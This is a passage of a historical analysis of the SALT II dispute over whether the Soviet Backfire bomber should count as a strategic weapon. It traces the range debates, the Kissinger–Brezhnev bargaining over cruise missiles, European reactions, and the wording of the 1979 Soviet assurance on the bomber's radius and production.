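Croker summarises the military's principle as requiring arms control agreements to rest on capabilities, not intent. A government can hide its intentions or change them in a day, but it needs longer to build a bomber force. If a treaty exempted Backfires because they were normally based near the Black Sea, one order could still move a squadron to the Arctic in an afternoon, putting it within reach of American cities. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee argued in December 1978 that an attack on the United States would involve only the weapons in existence at that moment. It called a promise that restrained the Backfire in peacetime but not in war "wholly irrelevant if not patently ridiculous".

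The Joint Chiefs could also point to the Bison, an old Soviet bomber that Moscow had agreed to count. General George Brown, Jones's predecessor as chairman, recommended including the Backfire because its characteristics were "similar or superior" to those of agreed heavy bombers. At the July 1975 meeting, Colby showed Ford a chart comparing the Soviet bombers, and Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, pointed out that it listed exactly the same range for the Backfire and the Bison. The Backfire could also refuel in the air, which the Bison could not do. If those figures were right, it is hard to see why a treaty should count the Bison but not the Backfire.

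That argument depended on the accuracy of the range estimate. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told the same meeting that the Bison was probably the more capable bomber. The reference books that Croker used supported this view, and the CIA's later figures showed a wider gap between the two aircraft.

Opponents of counting the Backfire as a strategic weapon said that it could attack the United States only on a one-way flight, which the *New York Times* in December 1974 called a suicide mission. The Heritage Foundation replied that American B-52 crews also planned one-way flights, landing at overseas bases in countries such as Turkey or Iran, and that Soviet negotiators knew this. Requiring a return flight would have held the Backfire to a standard that American war plans did not set for heavy bombers.

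A Backfire also did not need to be a very good intercontinental bomber to get past American defences. Colby told Ford that the Soviet Union had 10,000 surface-to-air missiles in place, while the United States had, in effect, no air defence. The House panel expected about 400 Backfires by 1985 and calculated that they would raise the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver by 25 to 30 percent. A table that the Heritage Foundation reprinted from *Military Review* listed 102 of the 138 leading American urban centres as at risk from the aircraft, 31 of them only if it refuelled.

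Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, made the issue public. Congress had liked the ceiling of 2,400 because it was the same for both countries. Leaving out a few hundred intercontinental-range bombers would make the limits unequal again. In December 1974 Jackson wanted fifty or so Backfires counted against the Soviet total, and early in 1977, when President Carter asked for his views in writing, he replied that the aircraft should count "pure and simple". He had a point, at least about appearances. Schlesinger had warned Ford in 1975 that the Soviet Union must not seem able to escape from equal numbers.

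### The case for mission

The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the CIA did not deny that the Backfire could reach the United States. State Department officials told Croker that a marginal ability to perform a mission did not show that the aircraft was designed for it. ACDA officials said that Soviet deployments had clearly borne out the 1975 estimate, which gave the bomber a mainly peripheral mission. The CIA had no formal say in policy, but one of its senior officials told Croker that nobody disputed the deployments, only whether Moscow would use the bomber against the United States if the need arose.

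These agencies could reply to the claim that intentions can change in a day with the majority's argument from the December 1976 estimate, that Moscow would first improve the aircraft or build tankers, which would give some warning. They were in effect assuming that the important changes would be slow and visible. In November 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the director of ACDA, told the Senate they were confident that American sensors would detect any pairing of tankers with Backfires.

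It was a reasonable bet but not a safe one. The Heritage Foundation counted 45 to 50 Bisons already converted into tankers and passed on reports of a new tanker based on the Il-76 transport. Tankers can refuel any aircraft with a probe, so a fleet built for other bombers could also have refueled the Backfire.

The remaining argument was that the bomber made no difference. The Soviet Union declared 2,348 launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea, which could already hit every important target in the United States more than once. Pentagon officials told Croker that the Backfire could only bomb what the missiles had already destroyed. It would also arrive hours after them, so it was useless for a surprise attack. Officials in Harold Brown's Pentagon, under Carter, called it the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy bomber, depending on how it was classed. Senator Sam Nunn,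 a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee whom colleagues saw as neutral on the treaty, thought the Soviet Union would be foolish to expend such a good theatre and naval aircraft on the United States. Any Backfire sent there on a one-way mission would be unavailable for the war in Europe or at sea, where it was far more useful.

The argument that the Backfire added little to the Soviet missile force is convincing as a judgment about danger. The House panel's figure of 25 to 30 percent sounds alarming mainly because it measures explosive power, and bombers carry a few very large bombs. But the argument is much weaker as a rule for a treaty, because a few dozen old Bisons also added little to more than two thousand missile launchers, and nobody proposed leaving them out for that reason.

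The agencies also mixed their reasons for thinking the Backfire was not strategic with their reasons for thinking Moscow would never agree to count it. The Soviet Union's refusal to count a weapon is not evidence of what the weapon is for. ACDA officials openly described the decision as a political judgment, not a substantive one.

### The Soviet definition and the American aircraft

When SALT opened in 1969, the Soviet Union proposed defining a weapon as strategic if it could strike the other side's homeland, wherever it started from. The Americans wanted instead to limit weapons of intercontinental range. They had nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers, known as forward-based systems, which could hit Soviet territory from there but lacked the range to attack from across an ocean. The Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States, so its definition would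 have covered many American aircraft and few Soviet ones.

The definition was self-serving, but it had some logic. A bomb does the same damage to a Soviet city whether the aircraft carrying it took off from Suffolk or Kansas. Paul Nitze told Croker that the Soviets had refused to discuss limits on air defences in the 1960s partly because they found American strategic and tactical aircraft hard to tell apart and needed the same defences to stop both.

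American negotiators replied that the purpose of the forward-based aircraft was to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces in Europe, and that bargaining them away in a two-country treaty would cause trouble within NATO. The Soviet side maintained its position for years. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79*, a declassified government history, describes a meeting in Moscow in October 1974 at which Brezhnev proposed 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,000 for the United States. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that the totals had to compensate for forward-based systems and for British and French nuclear weapons. The next day Brezhnev cut the gap from 400 to 200, and at Vladivostok a month later he accepted equal numbers without permanently giving up the demand for compensation. Kissinger told colleagues the following September that the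 Soviet Union reserved the right to raise the subject in the next negotiation.

The Americans could therefore not press the capability argument against the Backfire without inviting Moscow to revive the same argument against them. Kissinger admitted at that September meeting that if one-way missions counted, the United States would certainly have to consider its own forward-based systems. He then described visiting Mildenhall, an air base in Suffolk, where the commander had boasted that all his planes could reach Moscow. General Brown said that he had brought a map showing where the aircraft had orders to go. Kissinger answered that the commander had been talking about capability, not assignments. It was a joke between colleagues, but Brown had defended American aircraft with the same kind of evidence that the Joint Chiefs would not accept for the Backfire.

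The FB-111 was the closest American counterpart to the Backfire. It was the bomber version of a swing-wing fighter-bomber, and it weighed less than half as much as the Backfire and carried about two-thirds of the bomb load. Strategic Air Command, which also flew the B-52s, kept about seventy of them in New York State and New Hampshire. Ford asked in July 1975 whether they counted, and Colby replied that they did not have the range. He was narrowly right about flights from their home bases. Murmansk is about 3,260 nautical miles from Plattsburgh, New York, and Croker gives the aircraft's range as 3,100.

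But when Colby and others described what the Backfire might do, they assumed it could use Arctic airfields and tankers. Under the same assumptions, the FB-111 was also a strategic weapon. It could have flown one way from Fairbanks, Alaska, to Vladivostok, a distance of about 2,880 nautical miles. It could also have bombed Moscow from Mildenhall, England, and returned, a round trip of about 2,620 nautical miles. With a tanker, it could have reached the Soviet Union from New England.

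The table applies four possible rules to the aircraft that the two sides argued about.

| Rule for counting | Backfire | FB-111 | American fighter-bombers in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way flight, with forward airfields and tankers allowed | Counts | Counts | Count |
| One-way flight without refuelling, from normal bases in the home country | Counts on the Air Force's range; on the CIA's, Crimea is too far from New York | Just misses | Do not count |
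| Return flight without refuelling, from where the aircraft stand | Does not count | Does not count | Those with longer range count |
| Built mainly to attack the other homeland | Does not count | Probably counts | Mostly do not count |

Only the second rule could give American hard-liners the result they wanted, and only with the Air Force's estimate of the Backfire's range. The third rule gave Moscow the result it wanted. Both are reasonable ways to define a strategic aircraft, but because of where the two countries and their allies are located, each rule favours the country that would have proposed it.

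### Did anyone keep to one standard?

Neither government applied one test consistently. The United States judged the Backfire by what it could do and its own aircraft in Europe by what they were for. In September 1975 Schlesinger called these forward-based systems "alliance oriented" and said they were largely designed for other missions, which was also how he described the Backfire. He said the United States did not intend its sea-launched cruise missiles for an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, and complained that each side saw the other's capability and did "not look at the intention".

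The Soviet Union made the same switch in the opposite direction. It counted American aircraft by what they could reach, but asked the Americans to accept on Brezhnev's word that the Backfire was a medium bomber. Its position would have been consistent only if the Backfire had been unable to reach the United States. Croker also records a separate Soviet definition based on purpose, in which a heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft intended to destroy targets on land or at sea "in the enemy's deep rear or homeland". A Backfire sent to bomb a port in western Britain would seem to meet that definition.

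Kissinger's first position was more even-handed than most. Just after Vladivostok, he told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111 was a heavy bomber. In 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half of one. The committee rejected it, and Croker calls it a killer amendment because the Soviet Union would never have accepted it. The amendment did at least apply one scale to both countries' bombers, but its fractions look more like a compromise than a measurement, and it left out the American fighter-bombers in Europe.

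### The view from Europe

Washington's case for excusing the Backfire was that it had a different target, largely Western Europe. Croker quotes a line from the time: "while a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans." From Lvov, in the western Soviet Union, the bomber could attack almost all of Western Europe at low level.

Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, described the general problem in a London lecture in October 1977. He argued that SALT was fixing the superpowers' strategic forces at parity, so those forces cancelled each other out and the differences between East and West in tactical nuclear and conventional weapons mattered more. If the two countries limited only the weapons aimed at each other, they would "inevitably impair the security of the West European members" of NATO, unless the regional disparities were removed at the same time. The Backfire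 was a good example, because a Soviet promise not to use it against America would not protect Hamburg and, if kept, would leave more of the aircraft available for use against Europe.

West Germans had reason to care whether a weapon could hit West Germany from where it was based, but not whether it could cross the Atlantic. The Soviet definition of 1969 used the same test. But European governments could not simply demand that the treaty count the Backfire, because Moscow would then have asked to count the American aircraft in Europe that those governments relied on for defence. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee warned against any such exchange, because the United States had long promised its allies to keep those aircraft out of SALT II.

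The objection spread beyond Bonn. In a House of Lords debate on 26 June 1979, eight days after the signing in Vienna, a speaker described the Backfire and the SS-20, a new mobile Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe, as "entirely unconstrained by SALT limitations". According to the UK Parliament record, the speaker also said that the two weapons had modernised and considerably expanded the threat to Europe, though they had not created it. That is fair, since Soviet medium bombers had been able to reach European cities for two decades.

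The main European leaders still supported the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* describes how puzzled American critics were when Schmidt, the British prime minister James Callaghan and the French president all backed it in public despite their doubts. Schmidt travelled to the United States to argue for ratification, and at Harvard he called the treaty "a piece of world history", according to a 1979 press article in the online archive of CVCE, a research centre on European history. He could support the treaty while objecting to what it left out, because a Senate vote against it would not have brought the Backfire under its limits.

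## Why was the bomber not simply counted?

The Soviet Union already had to remove 254 launchers and bombers to reach the final ceiling of 2,250, and each Backfire that counted would have added one more. Scrapping all 156 Bear and Bison bombers would still have left it with 98 missile launchers to remove. If the 235 Backfires it had by 1984 had also counted, the total to remove would have been 489, including at least 333 missile launchers, about one in seven of all it had. With the 400 Backfires that the House panel expected by 1985, it would have had to remove at least 498 missile launchers, or more than one in five.

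The United States could meet the same ceiling by scrapping old B-52s in storage. But it stood to lose the long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to its target with a warhead, which it had not yet deployed. In January 1976 William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the United States was eight to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology. The Soviet Union wanted to ban every cruise missile with a range over 600 kilometres unless it was on a bomber that counted toward the ceiling. Each government wanted to limit the other's new weapon and keep its own unrestricted, and for four years the negotiators kept trying to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

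### From Vladivostok to Helsinki

The Vladivostok terms did not mention the Backfire. The Ford Library's *Fact Sheet on Vladivostok SALT Negotiations* lists the weapons that fell under the ceiling of 2,400, including some that nobody had built, such as ICBMs dropped from aircraft, but for bombers it lists only "heavy bombers". In his *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal, who worked on SALT for the National Security Council (NSC), pointed out to Kissinger that the Soviet side had previously written "strategic bombers". The new wording made it easier to argue that the Backfire counted, as a heavy bomber with a possibly non-strategic role, and that the FB-111 did not, as a medium bomber with a strategic one.

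This was clever, but it depended on calling the Backfire a heavy bomber, and Kissinger told reporters on background soon after the summit that it was not one. Brezhnev probably had that remark in mind in January 1976, when he told Kissinger that the American side had "admitted" this.

The Soviet delegation in Geneva proposed a draft treaty in February 1975 that excluded the Backfire, while the American draft in March included it. Neither side offered anything in return for a concession. The delegations argued fruitlessly over definitions through the spring, and Johnson eventually stopped the argument. NSC staff warned in a paper for a 25 July meeting (Ford Library, 1975) that the Soviet refusal to treat the Backfire as strategic "could be a major problem".

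Ford and Brezhnev met in Helsinki a few days later. Brezhnev said on 30 July that the latest American proposals had reached him practically as he was leaving home, according to the Ford Library's *Brezhnev Memcons* (1975), and the two men put off discussing arms control until 2 August. Kissinger ended that second conversation by listing five points of agreement, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces from the American record. They included bans on land-based cruise missiles of intercontinental range and on cruise missiles over 600 kilometres on aircraft other than bombers. None of the five concerned the Backfire, and Ford had only Brezhnev's word that it was not a strategic aircraft. Brezhnev had now said so personally to an American president, which made it harder for him to agree later to count the bomber.

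### Trading bombers for cruise missiles

After Helsinki, Ford's advisers looked for new approaches to what an NSC briefing in the Ford Library calls the "remaining problems" of the Backfire and cruise missiles, and came up with a separate limit for both. In September 1975 Kissinger offered Gromyko terms that would let the Soviet Union have 300 Backfires. In exchange, the United States could have about 200 cruise missiles on ships and would count its 75 FB-111s, roughly one American weapon for each Backfire. Kissinger later described these terms to the NSC, according to the State Department's minutes, and said Schlesinger had agreed to them. Schlesinger had even been willing to let the Backfire "run free" if Moscow promised never to raise forward-based systems again. The Soviet Union turned down Kissinger's offer.

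In January 1976 Ford approved a sequence of negotiating positions for Kissinger's upcoming trip to Moscow. The first, which Kissinger had already given to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, would have counted only Backfires built after 3 October 1977, exempting the about 120 that American officials expected to exist by then. In return, each American ship with long-range cruise missiles would count as one toward a lower ceiling of 1,320, which covered missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

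If Brezhnev refused, Kissinger could also offer to drop the American demand that the limit include about 115 Bears and Bisons used as tankers or for reconnaissance and anti-submarine patrols. That would have freed 115 places for Backfires, so in effect 235 Backfires could have been exempt from the limit.

The next fallback was another separate category, with up to 300 Backfires, or 400 if both countries lowered the main ceiling to 2,300. The United States could then have had 40 to 50 ships with up to 15 cruise missile launchers each. In one version that Kissinger worked out for the NSC, the 75 FB-111s would offset 75 of 400 Backfires, and 650 cruise missiles would offset the other 325 at two missiles per bomber. The working group that designed this category had noticed that if the Soviet Union could mix the two weapons under one limit of 300, it might deploy 275 Backfires and also 25 missile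 ships. The Americans therefore decided that the Soviet Union would have to choose either Backfires or missile ships.

Nobody could justify the exchange rates. General Brown said he did not know the right ratio, since a Backfire might carry as many as eight bombs. He also objected to counting the FB-111s, which he thought made his side concede twice. Kissinger said the numbers still mattered because of how the agreement would be presented. It would limit no American programme, so "our basic problem is pure public relations." Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger as Secretary of Defense, worried about the precedent that a "grey area" system would set for later negotiations.

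### Two days in Moscow

Kissinger met Brezhnev in the Kremlin on the morning of 21 January 1976. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Brezhnev rejected the opening position outright. He complained that the Americans wanted to limit Soviet arms that were not strategic while legalising new American arms that were. He then gave what he called an official figure for the bomber, 2,200 kilometres, which his interpreter explained was a radius.

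Kissinger asked about the flight conditions. Brezhnev said he did not know, and General Mikhail Kozlov of the General Staff answered for him. In the minutes, Kozlov says the aircraft flew at 18,000 metres, partly at supersonic speed, with a minimal load. Kissinger's report, which reached Ford in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, gives the height as 10,000 metres and the load as the maximum. One of the records is wrong. If it was Kissinger's report, the Soviet radius figure looked more plausible to Ford and his advisers than it was, since a bomber with a full load ought to have a shorter radius.

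Brezhnev said that if his figure for the Backfire's range was untrue, he would "stand exposed before the whole world". Kissinger replied that American generals doubled the bomber's range and Soviet generals halved it.

That evening Kissinger suggested a different trade, a separate five-year agreement, according to his *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President’s Assistant*. The Soviet Union would deploy no more than 275 Backfires before the end of 1982, and the United States would put long-range cruise missiles on no more than 25 ships. Both countries would also cut the main ceiling to 2,300 by 1980. He argued that the two weapons belonged together because the Soviet figure of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres for the Backfire was close to the 2,500 kilometres the Americans wanted for the missiles. The comparison was loose because it set the bomber's radius against the missile's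 range.

The NSC met in Washington at 5.30 that afternoon to discuss whether Kissinger should make this proposal, but he had already made it. The schedule in the Ford Library's *Kissinger Moscow Trip* (1976) shows the evening session ending at 6.30 p.m. in Moscow, which was 10.30 a.m. in Washington.

The meeting went badly for the plan. In the minutes, filed with Scowcroft's *Talking Points for Today's NSC Meeting on SALT* (1976), Admiral James Holloway explained that the Navy had no programme for cruise missiles on surface ships. It could have six suitable ships by the end of 1982, or ten to fifteen with the highest priority. Ford said he was "dumbfounded", because he had been acting on the Pentagon's own proposal to count such ships. Holloway then calculated that 25 ships with eight missiles each would carry 200 warheads, while 250 Backfires with four bombs each would carry 1,000. Clements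 said the ratio was backwards and the trade should be 250 ships for 25 Backfires.

Scowcroft replied that the two categories did not have to be equal, because the aim was to set aside weapons that did not fit elsewhere. He also expected the United States to be ready for large cruise missile deployments in 1982, just as the limit expired. This was a reasonable defence of the tactic, but it also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse.

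The offer would have constrained very little. Kissinger had told the NSC before he left that a limit of 25 ships "constrains us not at all". William Colby expected the Soviet Union to have about 340 Backfires in service by 1982, so a limit of 275 would have meant about 65 fewer. But the Soviet Union had only 235 even in 1984, so the limit would not have reduced the number.

Brezhnev answered the next evening. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 22 January, he called the idea "absolutely unacceptable" because it would limit a Soviet aircraft that was not strategic and let the United States create a new weapon that was. He then offered to include in the record of the negotiations an understanding that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range, provided that the Americans dropped the subject for good. He also offered to discuss reducing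 the ceiling to 2,300 or lower if the United States accepted a ban on land-based and ship-based cruise missiles with a range over 600 kilometres.

Kissinger asked whether the assurance ruled out changes to the airframe, and Brezhnev joked about stretching the fuselage from Archangel to Washington. Kissinger also pointed out that a Backfire left out of the count could not carry cruise missiles with a range over 600 kilometres, because the two sides had agreed to allow these only on bombers counted under the 2,400 limit. Gromyko called this irrelevant several times without saying yes or no. Later, when Kissinger joked about flying to Leningrad in a Backfire that lacked the range, Gromyko remarked that it could be refuelled.

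### From Ford's last offer to Carter's first

Back in Washington, Kissinger advised Ford to give up the trade. "We should forget about offsetting cruise missiles and Backfire," he said, according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976) for 25 January. He thought he could get a ceiling of 2,200 that excluded the Backfire, with some restraints on the aircraft. The United States would also send a letter warning that it would "do something" if the number of Backfires exceeded a certain level. The eventual settlement closely resembled this outline, apart from the ceiling.

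Ford did not take the advice in that form. In February he proposed finishing a treaty on the points already agreed and covering the Backfire and ship- and land-based cruise missiles in a separate, temporary arrangement while talks continued. Brezhnev rejected the proposal in March. Gromyko had already told Kissinger in Moscow that deferring the Backfire would be a present to the United States, because it would keep open a question the Soviet Union considered closed. Ford was also facing Ronald Reagan in the Republican primaries, so he had little room to offer more.

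Jimmy Carter, who defeated Ford that November, sent his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow in March 1977 with a choice of two proposals. The more ambitious one cut the ceiling to between 1,800 and 2,000. The Backfire would not count toward it if the Soviet Union accepted measures to keep the aircraft from becoming an intercontinental bomber, and the United States would keep cruise missiles with ranges of up to 2,500 kilometres. The other was to sign a treaty on the Vladivostok numbers and leave the Backfire and cruise missiles for later.

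The Soviet leaders turned down both of Carter's proposals. Fourteen months earlier, when the proposed cut was only 100 weapons, Brezhnev had told Kissinger that he could not revise the Vladivostok agreement, and had then asked for a broad cruise missile ban in return for a cut. Carter wanted a cut at least four times as large and offered no such ban. His alternative was deferral, a concession Gromyko had already refused to make.

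In May, Vance and Gromyko agreed in Geneva on a different structure, with a treaty to last until 1985, a short protocol and a statement of principles for the next round. This helped mainly with cruise missiles, because the protocol could restrict land-based and sea-based ones for a few years and the United States could regard the restriction as temporary. The structure had no similar place for the Backfire. Vance, Gromyko and Dobrynin discussed the bomber privately, and in 1977 Gromyko supplied a draft of the assurance that Brezhnev had first suggested to Kissinger. From then on, the two sides mostly bargained over what the Soviet Union would promise, although Washington did not officially abandon its demand to count the bomber.

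### Count or counter

American officials called their fallback "count or counter". Either the Backfire would count toward the ceiling, or the United States would respond with a system of its own outside the ceiling. Ford had similarly proposed in January 1976 to "offset a gray area system with a gray area system". Kissinger's proposed warning letter applied the idea without setting a number in advance.

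In the end, the United States reserved the right to build a bomber comparable to the Backfire without counting it, and told the Soviet Union so. On paper this restored the equality that Congress cared about, because the exemption now applied to both countries.

But the right to build a comparable bomber was worth much less to the United States than the Backfire was to the Soviet Union. A bomber with the Backfire's range suits a country with targets around its borders. An American version would have needed either tankers to reach the Soviet Union from home or bases in Europe and Asia, where Moscow would have objected to it as another forward-based system. The United States also had its FB-111s outside the count already, and it never built a comparable bomber.

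The administration also used the Backfire as leverage. By the summer of 1978 the negotiators had reduced the main disagreements to three, which Gromyko had listed in Geneva in July: the number of cruise missiles on each bomber, the dates for removing surplus weapons and ending the protocol, and the Backfire. A later removal deadline would give the Soviet Union more time to remove its 254 surplus weapons, and an earlier end to the protocol would free American cruise missiles from its limits sooner. The Americans wanted the same date for both, so that Moscow could not delay its cuts until after those limits expired.

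Carter met his advisers on 2 September 1978 to decide how to handle the remaining issues. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Paul Warnke said there was "no chance of counting Backfire" because counting it would reopen the question of forward-based systems, create verification problems and possibly lead to restrictions on the United States. Harold Brown wanted to keep the bomber as the final issue.

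General David Jones was less comfortable. He said a recent study had found that the Backfire had the same range as the B-52D on the same flight profile with the same payload. Soviet officers had mentioned ranges of up to 9,000 kilometres to American officers, and the figure came down only in talks between politicians. Jones worried that if the next agreement made deep cuts in everything that counted while the number of Backfires grew, the uncounted aircraft would become a much larger share of what was left. He did not claim that the bomber would matter in an all-out nuclear exchange. He could not say whether the Joint Chiefs would accept a treaty that did not count it, and he called it "our last arrow", which the United States should not use until the end.

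Carter agreed to hold the Backfire issue back. Although other issues mattered more militarily, he thought this one was politically almost as important as all the others combined, because the public could easily grasp that the treaty left out a bomber. Warnke was to tell Moscow that Carter was deeply concerned about the aircraft and would try to resolve the issue personally, but only if the Soviet Union settled everything else on the basis of the American package. That package put no limit on the number of air-launched cruise missiles before 1985. Carter added privately that everyone in the room understood "we will be forthcoming on Backfire". Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, feared that the Soviet Union would settle the rest, leave the bomber for the summit and put the burden on Carter. By early 1979 the two sides had settled most of the other issues, and the Backfire was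 still left for the summit.

### Which explanation holds up?

The United States kept reducing its demands. The table compares its numerical offers with the 235 Backfires the Soviet Union had by 1984, as if each limit had still applied that year.

| American position | Backfires free of the count | Places that 235 Backfires would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| March 1975: all count | None | 235 |
| September 1975: separate limit | 300 | None |
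| January 1976, opening offer: those built after October 1977 count | About 120 | About 115 |
| January 1976, with the sweetener | About 235 in effect | None |
| January 1976, fallback: separate limit | 300 or 400 | None |
| 21 January 1976: limit to the end of 1982 | 275 | None |

Only the terms in the first and third rows would have forced the Soviet Union to remove other weapons. Fear of losing missile launchers therefore explains why Moscow refused a full count, but not why it refused the later offers. Soviet planners may have intended to build more aircraft than they did, and accepting a separate limit also meant accepting American missile ships, which was a real drawback. Still, a government concerned only with the numbers would have had reason to explore those offers further.

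Brezhnev's personal commitment helps explain why the Soviets refused to count the Backfire. Dobrynin "guaranteed" to Kissinger that the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist party, would never agree to count it, because its members had accepted it as a peripheral attack system. But an ambassador has good reason to call his government's position immovable, and Dobrynin had recently predicted, wrongly, that Moscow would reject the January offer before Kissinger arrived. Soviet leaders also changed other positions. On 22 January, Brezhnev said that measuring missiles by both launching weight and throw-weight, roughly what a missile can carry, was too complicated, then accepted it minutes later in return for American acceptance of his rule on silo dimensions. He never made a similar concession on counting the Backfire. After Helsinki, a numerical limit would have implied that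 he had misled Ford about the aircraft.

The technical case for leaving the bomber out had little to do with the decision. Four days before Kissinger advised Ford to stop seeking an offset, Colby told the NSC that the Backfire had a radius of 2,700 to 2,900 nautical miles. Doubling that gives a range of 5,400 to 5,800 nautical miles, which is at least as long as the Air Force's estimate and longer than the CIA's. Carter likewise prepared to concede the point after Jones had compared the aircraft to a B-52D. Both presidents were willing to leave the bomber out while senior advisers were telling them that it could reach the United States. The belief that it added little to the Soviet missile force made the concession easier, but both presidents had initially asked for a count despite that belief.

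American interests best explain why Washington stopped insisting that the Backfire be counted. In return for deeper cuts, Brezhnev wanted concessions on cruise missiles, not on the Backfire. With a range of 2,500 kilometres, missiles based in Western Europe could cover all of European Russia, and Kissinger pointed out that the Soviet Union would have no equivalent. Insisting on the Backfire also risked a dispute over American aircraft based abroad. Kissinger expected the Politburo to ask why it should count the bomber if the United States did not count its forward-based systems. Two and a half years later, Warnke gave the same problem as his first reason for dropping the demand.

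The United States kept most of the cruise missile options it was protecting. The treaty set no maximum range for air-launched cruise missiles, although bombers carrying long-range ones counted toward the 1,320 ceiling. The protocol's restrictions on land-based and sea-based cruise missiles lasted only until the end of 1981, and in 1983 the United States began deploying land-based ones in Europe. No American record describes this as a direct exchange for the Backfire. Carter's instructions of September 1978 come closest, since they made his help on the bomber conditional on Soviet acceptance of the American terms for cruise missiles.

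## What did the Soviet Union promise, and was the promise binding?

The Soviet Union promised not to turn the Backfire into an intercontinental bomber and not to increase its production rate. Brezhnev handed Carter the promise in writing in Vienna on 16 June 1979, two days before they signed the treaty, and confirmed orally that production would not exceed thirty a year. Although none of this was in the treaty, the Carter administration told the Senate that the promise was binding. But Soviet negotiators had resisted giving anything stronger than a unilateral statement, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which backed the treaty, wanted Moscow to say explicitly that it was bound.

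### Two versions of the promise

Gromyko read the first version of the Soviet statement on the Backfire to Vance, in English, at the State Department on 22 September 1977, the day before he was due to see Carter. Gromyko had just made a conditional offer to limit land-based missiles with multiple warheads to 820. The Office of the Historian has published the short text in the American record of the meeting. In October 1978 the Soviet side informally gave the Americans a revised text, and Brezhnev's statement in Vienna followed it almost word for word.

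| Subject | September 1977 | June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the statement | "a good will gesture" | Phrase dropped |
| Type of aircraft | Calls it a medium-range bomber in passing | Asserts that it is a medium-range bomber |
| Present radius | 2,200 kilometres | No figure |
| Intercontinental capability | Soviet side "does not intend" to provide it | Same |
| Future radius | Soviet side "will not increase" it so as to allow strikes on US territory | Same |
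| Refuelling and other means | Soviet side does not "intend" to provide the capability this way | Same |
| Production | Soviet side "will not increase" the present rate | Same, with the figure of thirty given orally |

The later text is firmer in one respect because it is an undertaking, which a government can withdraw less easily than a gesture of goodwill. But it omits the only number in the earlier text. Without an agreed starting figure for the aircraft's radius, the United States could not have shown that the Soviet Union had increased it.

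The figure of 2,200 kilometres was a poor starting point because the Soviet side had given Kissinger an unclear account of the height, speed and load it assumed. In a Soviet record of a March 1977 conversation with Vance (Wilson Center, 1977), it is even given as the bomber's range, which would halve the radius. In April 1978 Gromyko agreed to supply a flight profile, which would have made the figure usable, but the October text contained neither the profile nor the figure.

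Both governments had reasons to leave the number out. American officials thought it far too low, and a statement that included it might have seemed to commit them to it. Leaving it out meant that Soviet officials no longer had to defend it. The State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* of 2 February 1979, published by the Office of the Historian, quotes the October text but does not explain the omission.

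The Soviet Union promised not to increase the bomber's radius "in such a way as to enable it to strike targets" on American territory, but it gave no figure for the radius. Taken literally, the promise was odd, because American territory includes Alaska. Anchorage is about 1,660 kilometres from the airfield at Anadyr, so a bomber with a radius of 2,200 kilometres could already attack the city and return. The negotiators presumably meant the rest of the continental United States, but the statement does not specify this. It also does not define whether a one-way flight counts as a strike, the question that had divided American officials since 1974.

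The Soviet side says what it "will not" do about radius and production, but only what it does not "intend" to do about intercontinental capability in general and refuelling in particular. A state can change its intentions without breaking a promise. Refuelling was also the quickest way to extend the aircraft's reach, so the weaker verb covered the more likely change. The distinction appears in the English of both the 1977 and 1979 versions, although a lawyer would have had to argue from the Russian original, which was attached to the American record.

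The refuelling clause does not mention equipment, so it does not ban probes on the Backfire or limit the number of Soviet tankers. Nor does it forbid crews to practise refuelling. American sensors might detect the probes, tankers and practice flights, but the Soviet Union could answer that a probe was for missions over the Atlantic or the Norwegian Sea.

Neither version mentions payload. American officials wanted to read the promise as also ruling out upgrades to the bomber's range and payload, but the Soviet side did not accept that reading. Payload matters because an aircraft that can lift more weight can carry more fuel in place of weapons. The Soviet Union could have increased the bomber's payload for use in Europe and denied that it had changed the radius, although the same change would have made longer flights easier.

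### How thirty a year got into the record

In his 1977 text, Gromyko promised not to exceed the "present rate" of production but did not give the rate. The Americans wanted a number, and it took them almost two years to get one.

Vance raised the Backfire in Moscow in April 1978. In his cable home, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, he called the discussion "hard going indeed". He reported that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wanted General Rowny to try flying a Backfire from the Soviet Union to Cuba without refuelling, and promised flowers for his widow. The Soviets said they would not go beyond a unilateral statement of goodwill. They agreed that the United States could reply orally that it was signing the treaty partly in reliance on that statement, and they understood that Congress would receive the reply.

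The Soviet version of the statement now offered the assurance on production only "as a matter of information", which could have turned a promise about future production into a report on current production. Soviet officials insisted that the phrase had been in the September text. The American record of September does not contain it, though that text opens by saying that the Soviet side "informs" the American side. The next day, Vance cabled that Gromyko would consider changing the phrase, and the October text left it out.

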